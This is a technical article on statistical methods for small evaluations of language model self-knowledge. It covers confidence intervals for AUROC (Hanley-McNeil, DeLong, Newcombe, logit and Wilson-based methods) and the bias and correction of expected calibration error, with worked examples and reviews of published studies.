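Hanley and McNeil published the best-known variance formula for AUROC in 1982. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, compare it with several alternatives. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of right trials and n₀ the number of wrong ones, the squared standard error is:

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

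The term A(1 − A) is the variance of a single pair when there are no ties. The other two terms account for pairs that share a trial. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen right trials both have higher confidence than the same wrong trial. If the two comparisons were independent, Q₁ would equal A², so Q₁ − A² is the covariance between pairs that share a wrong trial. Q₂ − A² is the covariance between pairs that share a right trial.

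An evaluator with the raw data can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For people without the data, Hanley and McNeil offered a shortcut that assumes confidence follows an exponential distribution in each group, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The formula then requires only the AUROC and the two counts, so readers can use it to check published results.

Suppose an evaluation of 50 trials gives an AUROC of 0.70. Then Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and A² is 0.49. With 25 right and 25 wrong trials, the numerator is 0.21 + 24 × 0.048 + 24 × 0.086, or 3.45. Dividing by 625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.074. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a half-width of 0.15, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.85.

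The table gives the half-width for other baseline accuracies. Its last column uses a variant from Newcombe (2006), which replaces both n₁ and n₀ in the numerator with their average.

| Right and wrong trials | Half-width, Hanley-McNeil | Half-width, Newcombe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 25 and 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 35 and 15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 40 and 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
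| 45 and 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The AUROC interval is about as wide for a model with 70% accuracy as for one with 50%, but it gets much wider as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. For example, 500 trials at 9% accuracy give about the same half-width (0.09) as 134 trials at 50%. At these extremes, adding more of whichever kind of trial is more common, right or wrong, barely narrows the interval. With five wrong trials and 45 right ones, the Hanley-McNeil half-width is 0.21, and an unlimited supply of right trials would only reduce it to 0.19.

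### Why five right trials seem worse than five wrong ones

The Hanley-McNeil column shows lower precision for an evaluation with 5 right and 45 wrong trials than for one with 45 right and 5 wrong. This difference comes from the formula's assumption that confidence is exponentially distributed. The spread of an exponential distribution grows with its mean, and right trials have higher confidence on average, so the formula assumes that their confidence also varies more. A small sample gives a less precise picture of a more variable group, so under this assumption having few right trials reduces precision more than having few wrong ones.

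Language models often show the opposite pattern. Their stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, with a tail toward lower values, as with the Qwen model whose stated confidence was exactly 95% more than half the time. Applying the exponential distribution to the shortfall from 100% may then be more realistic. Wrong trials have the larger shortfall and so the larger spread, which reverses the order of the two half-widths. The half-width is now 0.27 with 45 right and 5 wrong, and 0.21 with 5 right and 45 wrong. If confidence in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, the half-width would be 0.24 in both cases, the same as Newcombe's variant gives.

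The choice of assumption can greatly change the interval for a real result. Nazzal's medical study reported an AUROC of 0.876 from 101 right and 7 wrong trials. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives an interval from 0.78 to 0.97. Reversing the assumption increases the half-width from 0.09 to 0.17, so the interval would run from 0.71 to above 1. Nobody can tell from the summary figures which interval is closer to the truth.

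Cho and colleagues argue that the formula also underestimates the variance in general, so they divide by (n₁ − 1)(n₀ − 1) instead. This barely changes the half-width in the balanced case, but it raises the half-widths of 0.21 and 0.27 to 0.24 and 0.30.

### DeLong's method

An evaluator who has each trial's confidence doesn't need to assume a distribution. The method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 measures the spread within each group from the data in four steps.

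1. For each right trial, find the share of wrong trials that have lower confidence, counting ties as half.
2. For each wrong trial, find the share of right trials that have higher confidence, again counting ties as half.
3. Calculate the sample variance of each list of shares and divide it by the number of trials in that list.
4. Add the two results. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the AUROC.

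The average of each list is the AUROC. The method counts each trial as one observation, however many pairs it belongs to, so 45 right and 5 wrong trials give 45 and 5 observations. If the shares for the five wrong trials differ a lot, the standard error will be large, and adding more right trials won't reduce it much.

This is a better default than the Hanley-McNeil shortcut because it uses the data to determine which group varies more. But it has to estimate a variance from each group, and a variance estimated from five numbers is unreliable.

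### When the only score is the decision

Many delegation tests record no confidence number, so AUROC has to be calculated only from the model's decisions to answer or delegate. In the shared example, AUROC is 0.54, the average of the share of right trials the model answered (17/25) and the share of wrong trials it delegated (10/25).

The two rates come from different trials, so their variances add. The standard error is half the square root of that sum:

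½ × √(0.68 × 0.32/25 + 0.40 × 0.60/25) = 0.068

The interval runs from 0.41 to 0.67, a half-width of 0.13. The data are compatible with both no self-knowledge and a fairly useful amount of it.

DeLong's method gives nearly the same interval, with a tiny difference because its variances divide by 24 instead of 25. For each right trial, it calculates the share of wrong trials ranked below it, counting ties as half. The 17 right trials that the model answered each rank above the 10 delegated wrong trials and tie with the 15 answered ones, so their share is (10 + 7.5)/25 = 0.70. The 8 right trials that it delegated only tie with the 10 delegated wrong ones, so their share is 0.20. For each wrong trial, the method calculates the share of right trials ranked above it, which is 0.34 for the 15 answered and 0.84 for the 10 delegated. The shares average 0.54 across the right trials and across the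 wrong trials, and the interval's half-width is 0.135.

The Hanley-McNeil shortcut would give 0.16, which is too wide. It assumes no ties, but more than half of the 625 pairs here are tied. A tie always scores ½, so it varies less than a pair that scores 0 or 1. Cho and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a quarter of the share of ties from the first term.

The two-rate formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval it is based on. For example, the earlier model with 25 right and 25 wrong trials answered only five questions, all correctly, and had an AUROC of 0.60. All 25 wrong trials went to the teammate, so the formula treats that 100% rate as having no uncertainty and gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.68. A safer method starts from the Wilson interval for each rate. To find the lower limit for AUROC, the evaluator takes the distance from each rate to its lower Wilson limit, squares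 the two distances, adds them, halves the square root of the sum, and subtracts the result from the estimate. The upper limit uses the distances to the upper Wilson limits, and the result is added instead. This method gives 0.51 to 0.70 for this model and 0.41 to 0.66 for the shared example, which is practically the same as before.

An AUROC based on a model's decisions whether to answer isn't comparable with one based on graded confidence, because a decision discards the ranking within each side of the threshold. Suppose a model has an internal signal with an AUROC of 0.70, normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong trials. If the model answers whenever the signal is above the midpoint between the two groups' means, its decisions have an AUROC of only 0.64. If a weak teammate leads the model to answer 90% of the questions it would get right, the AUROC of its decisions drops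 to 0.60, even though the internal signal is unchanged.

### How the intervals perform in small samples

Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, tested AUROC intervals when one class is very small. Banks face this problem when they check whether a credit score separates borrowers who default from those who don't, because a portfolio may have only a handful of defaults in a year. He simulated 5 to 50 defaulters against 250 borrowers who did not default. The true AUROC was about 0.72 for continuous scores and 0.71 for a 17-grade rating system. For each setting, he ran 100 experiments and compared a bootstrap interval from 999 resamples with one based on the normal approximation.

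| Defaulters | Bootstrap, continuous | Normal, continuous | Bootstrap, 17 grades | Normal, 17 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 81 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 93 |

Each figure is the number of intervals, out of 100, that contained the true AUROC. With so few trials, each figure is uncertain by several points. An observed 88, for example, has a Wilson interval from 80% to 93%. The difference between 87 and 90 could therefore easily be due to chance, but with five defaulters all four figures are clearly below 95. Tasche concludes that the normal interval is preferable with fewer than 20 defaulters, and that the methods perform about equally well above that.

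The bootstrap works poorly in such small groups. Five different values allow only 126 different resamples, so 999 draws mostly repeat one another, and ties reduce the number further. Resampling also understates the spread because it divides by the number of trials instead of one fewer when computing the variance. For a group of five, this makes the group's contribution to the standard error about 11% too small.

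With only five cases in one class, an AUROC estimate and its interval can both be far off. In one of Tasche's simulated samples, the five defaulters all happened to come from the bad end of the rating scale, so the estimated AUROC was 0.952, while the true value was 0.714. Their ratings also happened to be similar, which made the intervals narrow. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.914 to 1 and the normal one from 0.90 to 1, so both excluded the true value.

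Confidence intervals for a high AUROC are less reliable, even when neither the positive nor the negative group is tiny. Cho and colleagues simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 cases, with 50% or 70% of cases positive and 10,000 repetitions per setting. They mainly studied missing data but also report coverage for complete data, averaged over the sample sizes and positive shares.

| True AUROC | DeLong | Hanley-McNeil shortcut | Newcombe |
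|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.90 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

All of these intervals are symmetric, with the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the AUROC is near 1, they fail in the same way as the Wald interval for a rate near 100%. If a sample's AUROC is too high, its standard error is also too small, so the interval is centered too high and is too narrow. Cho and colleagues consider symmetric intervals worth using only up to a true AUROC of 0.95. Newcombe's variant did best throughout, but the simulated scores were normal with nearly equal spread in the two groups, which suits a formula that treats the groups alike.

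### Intervals on the logit scale

A logit transformation lets the interval be asymmetric. The logit of an AUROC, A, is the natural logarithm of A/(1 − A), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that it is unbounded. The evaluator divides the standard error of the AUROC by A(1 − A), forms the interval as logit(A) plus or minus 1.96 times the result, and converts both limits back to the AUROC scale.

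For an AUROC of 0.95 with 45 right and 5 wrong trials, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.033. The symmetric interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. The logit interval runs from 0.83 to 0.99. At an AUROC of 0.70 with 25 trials in each group, the two intervals differ little: the symmetric interval runs from 0.55 to 0.85 and the logit interval from 0.54 to 0.82.

Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, tested DeLong's standard error with this transformation. They drew 10,000 data sets for each setting, with true AUROCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For a single AUROC, coverage was between 94.5% and 95.7% in every setting, including the smallest, with 63 cases in total. By comparison, Cho and colleagues found 91.4% coverage for the symmetric DeLong interval at a true AUROC of 0.9. The two studies' designs differ,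 so the transformation may explain only part of the gap.

However, the study covers only favourable conditions. The scores were normally distributed, without ties, and one group was at most twice as large as the other. Even in the sample of 63, the smaller group had 21 members. The study therefore supports the logit interval for a model with 50% or 67% accuracy. It doesn't show how the interval performs with 45 right and 5 wrong trials, or with a model that uses only eight different confidence values. Tasche's results for groups of five to 15 suggest caution in those cases.

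### When the model separates its answers perfectly

With only a few wrong trials, a model can easily have higher confidence on every right trial than on every wrong one, which makes the AUROC exactly 1. In DeLong's method, all the shares in both lists then equal 1, so their variances are zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The logit transformation doesn't fix this, because the logit of 1 is infinite. Bootstrapping also fails, because every resample draws from the same perfectly separated trials.

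An evaluator can get a sensible lower limit by applying the Wilson interval's approach to AUROC. Cho and colleagues call the result a score-type interval. It requires a formula that gives the standard error for any candidate AUROC, not just the observed one, so the evaluator has to go back to Hanley and McNeil's formula or Newcombe's.

When the observed AUROC is 1, Newcombe's formula gives an interval from 0.92 to 1 for 25 right and 25 wrong trials, and from 0.79 to 1 for 45 right and 5 wrong. For the second split, the original Hanley-McNeil formula would give a lower limit of 0.89, or 0.74 with the exponential assumption reversed. An evaluator can't tell from the data which limit is correct, so a cautious one would report the counts and not rely on the exact limit. Cho and colleagues also mention Obuchowski and Lieber's (2002) exact method for estimates close to 1.

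If the score is the model's decision to answer or delegate, the Wilson-based method above needs no distributional assumption. A model that answers all 45 trials it would get right and delegates all 5 it would get wrong gets an AUROC interval from 0.78 to 1. This result is compatible with a model that would delegate only slightly more than half of its errors in the long run.

### Lucky guesses limit how high AUROC can go

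Even with unlimited trials, two models with equally good self-knowledge can have different AUROCs. For example, a model might know the answers to some four-option multiple-choice questions, guess at random on the rest, and always know which it is doing. Its confidence is high when it knows the answer and low when it guesses. No model could have better self-knowledge than this, because whether a random guess is correct depends only on chance.

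If this model has 40% accuracy, it answers 20% of the questions correctly with high confidence and guesses on the other 80% with low confidence. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds 20 percentage points to its accuracy. Half of its right trials have low confidence, and they tie with the wrong trials, which are all guesses. The AUROC is ½ × (0.50 + 1) = 0.75. At 70% accuracy, the model answers 60% of the questions with high confidence and guesses another 10% correctly, so six-sevenths of its right trials have high confidence, and the AUROC is 0.93. With accuracy p and four options, the AUROC is 7/6 − 1/(6p).

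| Baseline accuracy | AUROC with four options | AUROC with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Fewer guesses succeed when a question has more options. On short-answer questions, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, the model would have an AUROC of almost 1 at any accuracy. A model's AUROC should therefore differ between multiple-choice and short-answer versions of the same questions, such as the ones Ackerman made, even if its self-knowledge is identical on both.

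AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, and a wider range of difficulty makes a model look more self-aware. A model that had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and knew this, would state 70% every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but every pair of a right and a wrong answer would tie, so its AUROC would be 0.5. If it instead had a 90% chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, and stated those chances, its accuracy would still be 70% but its AUROC would be 0.74.

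### What research on human metacognition does about it

Psychologists have struggled for years with AUROC's dependence on accuracy. In a standard model of perception, a participant receives a noisy signal, chooses the side of the midpoint it falls on, and is more confident the further it lies from the midpoint. A participant who reports that confidence perfectly has an AUROC of 0.66 when 69% of their choices are right, and 0.80 when 84% are. Making the images clearer would therefore seem to improve the participant's insight into their own mind, even though it only makes the images easier to judge.

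In *How to Measure Metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) recommend correcting for this problem with a measure called meta-d′. In a two-choice task, d′ measures how well the participant can tell the options apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a participant with perfect access to their own evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ should be 1 for a participant with perfect insight, at any level of difficulty.

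The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of task performance. In *Measuring Metacognitive Performance*, Guggenmos (2021) examined a large collection of human confidence data and found that none of the popular measures was independent of performance and that many studies had too few trials for reliable scores. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Current Methods for Measuring Metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures and still found many strong dependencies on performance. Meta-d′ also assumes a choice between two options, so it doesn't transfer directly to four-option questions or free-form answers.

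A simple correction for language models shows why such measures need so many trials. An evaluator could subtract 0.5 from the observed AUROC and divide by the most that the know-or-guess model could gain over 0.5. The smaller that maximum gain, the more the division widens the interval. Suppose a model with 40% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.70. It has achieved 0.20 of a possible 0.25, or 80%. But with 50 trials, the half-width of the AUROC's interval is about 0.15, and dividing by 0.25 turns that into 61 percentage points, which makes the corrected score nearly useless. At 70% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.80 gives a corrected score of 70% plus or minus 29 points.

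In a small evaluation, it is usually better to leave AUROC uncorrected and report baseline accuracy and the number of answer options next to it. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the same questions avoids much of the problem.

### AUROC in a current study

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) relies on AUROC for almost all of its conclusions. In the experiments, a model answered a question and stated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or abstained. Kumaran asked whether the stated confidence predicts this later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

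He calculated two AUROCs from the same trials, one comparing right with wrong answers and the other comparing commitments with abstentions, and subtracted the first from the second. To get an interval for this difference, he drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples of whole trials and recalculated both AUROCs each time. Keeping each trial's confidence, correctness and decision together preserves any noise the two AUROCs share.

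In four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, confidence stated in words gave gaps from 0.05 to 0.26, and confidence from token probabilities gave gaps from −0.06 to 0.14. Across the 16 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the average gap for token probabilities was 0.015. Its 95% interval, from −0.04 to 0.07, excludes 0.16, the average gap for stated confidence over all the experiments.

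Lucky guesses put a ceiling on the AUROC for correctness but not on the AUROC for the model's own decision, which complicates comparing the two. Suppose the model that knows or guesses has four options and 53.9% accuracy, the lowest accuracy in Kumaran's study on questions from SimpleQA. If it committed whenever it knew and abstained whenever it guessed, its confidence would predict its decision with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.86. The gap would be 0.14 even though the model's confidence reflects only whether it knows the answer.

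Kumaran recognises the closely related problem that any graded confidence signal will predict a decision based on it better than it predicts a right-or-wrong outcome. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance level. This is much better evidence for his conclusion than the gap alone, although it depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's information about its answers.

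The paper describes AUROC as independent of base rates and accuracy. This is true when only the number of right trials changes. If an evaluator discarded half of them at random, the expected AUROC would stay the same and only the interval would widen. But when a model is more accurate, a smaller share of its right answers are lucky guesses, so its confidence in right answers has a different distribution. In Kumaran's data, this could explain differences of a few hundredths between models, but not the low AUROCs. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 65%, for which the know-or-guess ceilings are between 0.86 and 0.94, while the AUROCs for correctness were only 0.62 to 0.80 with token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 with stated confidence.

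Ties limit AUROC far more severely in one of the results, where Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on over 98% of its answers to the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro. Even if every lower confidence had been on a wrong answer, the AUROC for correctness could not have exceeded about 0.52. Kumaran excluded this case from his tests of numeric confidence.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2, had a much wider range of baseline accuracy, from 7% to 94%. They abstained on 4% to 46% of the questions. At 7% accuracy, it takes nearly 300 trials to get 20 right answers, the number at which Tasche's bootstrap intervals became dependable for continuous scores. If a model abstains on 4% of the questions, it takes 500 trials to observe 20 abstentions.

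## Why does calibration error look too high when trials are few?

ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on five questions and would get 70% of such questions right in the long run. The closest it can come on these five is three or four right, which is 60% or 80% accuracy, so the gap is at least ten percentage points. The average gap is 17 points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

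### The expected score of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a bin holds m trials with confidences close to c, and the model is calibrated. The number of right answers then has variance m × c(1 − c), so the gap between accuracy and confidence has a standard deviation of √[c(1 − c)/m]. ECE uses the absolute size of the gap. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations. Weighting each bin by its share of the trials, m/n, gives:

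expected ECE ≈ (0.80/n) × the sum over bins of √[m × c(1 − c)]

If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over ten equally filled bins, each bin has n/10 trials and √[c(1 − c)] averages 0.395. The expected ECE is then 0.80 × √10 × 0.395/√n, which is almost exactly 1/√n. That is 0.14 at 50 trials, 0.045 at 500 and 0.01 at 10,000. The normal approximation is adequate even with five trials per bin, where the binomial distribution gives 0.145 rather than 0.141.

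This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the half-width of an interval does, but it is always upward. An evaluator who runs 20 separate 50-trial evaluations and averages the 20 ECEs will still get about 0.14 for a calibrated model. Pooling the 1,000 trials before computing ECE would reduce that to 0.03.

The bias is largest for calibrated models. If a model is overconfident by 30 points in some bin, chance makes the observed gap slightly larger or smaller, and these errors cancel over repetitions. Taking the absolute value turns noise in both directions into an increase only when the true gap is close to zero. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed this pattern by simulating models with known calibration errors. With 200 trials, a measured ECE of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences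 were distributed.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the smaller bias of a miscalibrated language model. It drew 100 random subsets of each size from a set of 771 questions about gender and occupations. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500, so the small samples added only about 0.02. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. (The second figure is too low for a new sample of 500, because subsets that each contain most of the 771 questions overlap heavily. About 0.012 would be realistic.)

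### Bins, confidence levels and accuracy

The formula depends on the bins that contain trials, not on the number of bins defined in the evaluator's code. A calibrated model that states only a few confidence levels fills few bins, so its expected ECE is lower.

| Confidences of a calibrated model | Baseline accuracy | Bins occupied | Expected ECE, 50 trials | Expected ECE, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
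| 95% every time | 95% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 70% every time | 70% | 1 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 50% every time | 50% | 1 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| 80% on 64% of trials, 40% on the rest | 66% | 2 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 75% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.045 |

The first three rows show the effect of baseline accuracy. Outcomes vary most when the chance of being right is 50%, so a calibrated model with 95% accuracy has less than half the expected ECE of one with 50% accuracy. A more accurate model can therefore appear better calibrated than a weaker one even when both are perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this dependence on accuracy as especially problematic.

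When confidences are spread out, the number of bins affects a calibrated model's expected ECE more than its accuracy does. The expected ECE grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. With 50 trials whose confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it is 0.10 for five bins, 0.14 for ten and 0.20 for twenty. If every trial had its own bin, it would be 0.33, and ECE would be almost useless as a measure of calibration.

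Using fewer bins can hide real calibration error. A model may be overconfident in one half of a bin and underconfident in the other, and the two errors cancel in the bin's average. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. In an experiment with 25,000 images, the estimate with 15 bins was about 0.02, but the model's real error was at least twice as high. With that many images, noise can't explain the gap. With 50 trials, noise is usually a bigger problem than cancellation, so fewer bins make sense.

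Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. Following their analysis, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a version of ECE in which the number of bins is the cube root of the number of trials, rounded down. This gives three bins for 50 trials and seven for 500. With three equally filled bins and evenly spread confidences, the expected ECE at 50 trials falls from 0.14 to 0.08.

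The evaluator can also choose between bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and bins of equal mass, which hold equal numbers of trials. Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal mass because it was consistently less biased in their simulations of image classifiers. However, they measured calibration error with squared gaps, and the advantage doesn't always carry over to ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. Suppose a calibrated model has 50 trials, with 40 at a confidence near 95% and ten spread evenly from 45% to 85%. With squared gaps, the square root of the expected error is 0.15 for ten equal-width bins and 0.13 for ten equal-mass bins. With absolute gaps, the order reverses, and the expected ECE is 0.07 for equal width and 0.09 for equal mass, because equal-mass binning splits the 40 similar trials into eight small, noisy groups. If half of the confidences are exactly 95%, equal-mass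 binning also has to split tied trials arbitrarily.

### Why the bootstrap makes the problem worse

The bootstrap treats the observed trials as if they were the population. In a small sample from a calibrated model, the observed trials already have chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, and resampling adds a second round of noise of about the same size. Because the two rounds are independent, their combined standard deviation is about √2 times that of one round. In the ten-bin case with 50 trials, the true calibration error is zero, the observed ECE averages 0.14, and the bootstrap values average about 0.20. The bootstrap values are therefore further from the truth, on average, than the estimate whose error an evaluator would use them to judge.

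A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, the lowest possible value. A bootstrap resample scores zero only if confidence and accuracy match exactly in every bin, which almost never happens. The 2.5th percentile of the resamples is therefore above zero, and a percentile interval excludes the true value for practically every calibrated model. The problem remains when a smooth curve replaces the bins. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reports bootstrap intervals for this version of ECE and warns that they need not contain the estimate itself.

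*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) tested bootstrap intervals at many levels of miscalibration, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 trials at each level. Coverage was far below the intended 90% for models with small calibration errors. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data, the bootstrap interval for calibration error was 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The paper's own method, which allows for the boundary at zero, gave 0% to 8.27%.

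### A simulation test on 50 trials

An evaluator can avoid the problem by using resampling to estimate how large an ECE the same confidences would produce if they were calibrated. Bröcker and Smith proposed this kind of resampling for probability forecasts in 2007. The resampling test has four steps.

1. Keep every stated confidence as it is.
2. For each trial, draw a new outcome that is right with a probability equal to the stated confidence.
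3. Compute ECE from the new outcomes, using the same bins as for the real ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and find the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

In the shared 50-trial example, we assumed confidences of 80% on the 32 answered questions and 40% on the 18 delegated ones, which gave an ECE of 0.188. A simulated evaluation with the same confidences might have 27 right in the first group and 6 in the second, compared with the expected 25.6 and 7.2. Its ECE would be (1.4 + 1.2)/50 = 0.052.

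With only two confidence levels, the binomial formula gives the whole distribution exactly. The simulated ECE averages 0.070, and in 95% of repetitions it is no higher than 0.136. It reaches 0.188 in only 0.5% of repetitions, so the example is good evidence of miscalibration. The Wilson interval for each group shows where the problem lies, which the test doesn't. For the answered questions, the interval runs from 36% to 69%, well below the stated 80%, while the interval for the delegated ones easily includes 40%.

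The same ECE could be weak evidence of miscalibration for a different model. If the 50 confidences were spread over ten bins with five trials in each, calibrated models would have an average ECE of 0.145, and about one in ten would score 0.188 or more. An ECE is therefore hard to judge without the distribution of confidences, which the simulation takes into account.

In a small evaluation, a language model's measured calibration error can easily fall within the range expected from a calibrated model. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) studied how the amount of reasoning affects calibration, using 47 trick questions and three random seeds. After filtering, each condition had about 40 to 50 valid responses. One model had an ECE of 0.044 without reasoning and 0.050 (standard deviation 0.049 across seeds) with a medium amount. The paper rightly treats the two as indistinguishable. Neither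 is clearly distinguishable from zero, since a calibrated model that stated 80% on each of 45 questions would have an average ECE of 0.048. The paper considers this sample size the minimum for a stable ECE, which seems optimistic.

Some miscalibration is so large that the bias hardly matters. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85 for ten models on HLE, a very difficult benchmark. These are far above any value in the table of calibrated models.

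A test that finds no significant miscalibration may have had too few trials to detect it. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with evenly spread confidences and allowed false alarms in 5% of cases. With fewer than 500 trials, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%. They needed more than 10,000 trials to detect an error of 2%. The simulation test can support the claim that a model is miscalibrated, but it doesn't give an interval for the size of the error.

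### Correcting the estimate

The size of the error is easier to estimate with squared gaps. In each bin, the observed squared gap equals, on average, the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. An evaluator can estimate that variance from the bin's trials and subtract it. Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker proposed corrections of this kind for weather forecasts in 2012.

Sun and colleagues use an estimator that subtracts confidence from outcome on each trial. Within each bin, it multiplies the differences for every pair of distinct trials and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, a positive difference on one trial doesn't make a positive difference on another more likely, so the products average zero. If the model is overconfident, the differences are negative on average, so the average product is positive. Leaving out the product of each difference with itself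 removes the noise that inflates the ordinary estimate. A bin with a single trial has no pairs, so the estimator excludes it.

For the 32 answered questions in the example, the observed gap is −8.6/32 = −0.269 and its square is 0.0722. The estimated noise is 0.0080, so the corrected square is 0.0642. For the 18 delegated questions, the gap is 0.044 and its square is 0.0020, which is less than the estimated noise of 0.0145, so the corrected square is −0.0125. A true squared gap can't be negative, but keeping the negative estimate offsets bins where chance made the gap too large. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.64 × 0.0642 − 0.36 × 0.0125 = 0.037, compared with 0.047 before correction. Their square roots, 0.19 and 0.22 respectively, are on the same scale as ordinary ECE, although squaring gives large gaps more weight.

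Kumar and colleagues prove that, because of this cancellation, the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected method, but in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected method. The benefit is smaller for a language model that states only two or three confidence levels. Reporting zero when the overall result is negative brings back some upward bias.

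Roelofs and colleagues propose a different remedy, called ECE_SWEEP. It starts with two equal-mass bins, adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, and then goes back to the previous number of bins. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, so a drop is probably noise. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the corrected estimator. For perfectly calibrated models the corrected estimator was better, partly because ECE_SWEEP chose too many bins. The corrected estimator is therefore the better choice for checking whether a model is calibrated at all. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE_SWEEP for all its calibration results on language models, where the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence may be less secure than for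 the classifiers in the simulations.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that ordinary, absolute ECE has no unbiased estimator even in the simplest setting, so no such correction can remove the bias entirely. They propose an estimator that errs on the low side instead. It divides the trials into several parts and uses all but one to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence. On the remaining part, it averages the differences between outcomes and confidences, counting a difference as positive if it has the learned direction and as negative otherwise. It repeats this with each part held out in turn.

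For a calibrated model, the learned directions are unrelated to the outcomes on new trials, so the estimate averages zero. For a miscalibrated model, every wrongly learned direction lowers the estimate, so it is a lower bound on average. In tests on data built from real classifiers, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-outcome problems. With 50 trials it would often learn the wrong direction, so its estimate could be much too low. Reporting it next to ordinary ECE, which tends to be too high, would at least give readers an estimate that tends to be too low.

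### An interval for squared calibration error

A corrected estimate still needs an interval, and the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors doesn't work when the true calibration error is zero. Sun and colleagues explain why with a simpler problem, estimating the square of an average. If the true average is well away from zero, the error in the estimated square is roughly normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the true average is zero, the error has a different distribution and shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. Squared calibration error behaves similarly, so the same standard error formula doesn't work for both calibrated and miscalibrated models.

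The method calculates the corrected estimate and two measures of its spread. The measure for miscalibrated models comes from the data and determines the interval's upper and lower limits, with an adjustment that keeps the lower limit from going below zero. The measure for calibrated models can be calculated in advance and sets a threshold. The interval includes zero only if the estimate is below this threshold. Taking square roots of the limits gives an interval on the ordinary ECE scale.

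An interval can thus have zero as its lower endpoint without including zero. For one image classifier, the interval ran from 0% to 2.86% but excluded 0%. The data therefore showed that the model was miscalibrated but set no useful lower limit on the amount.

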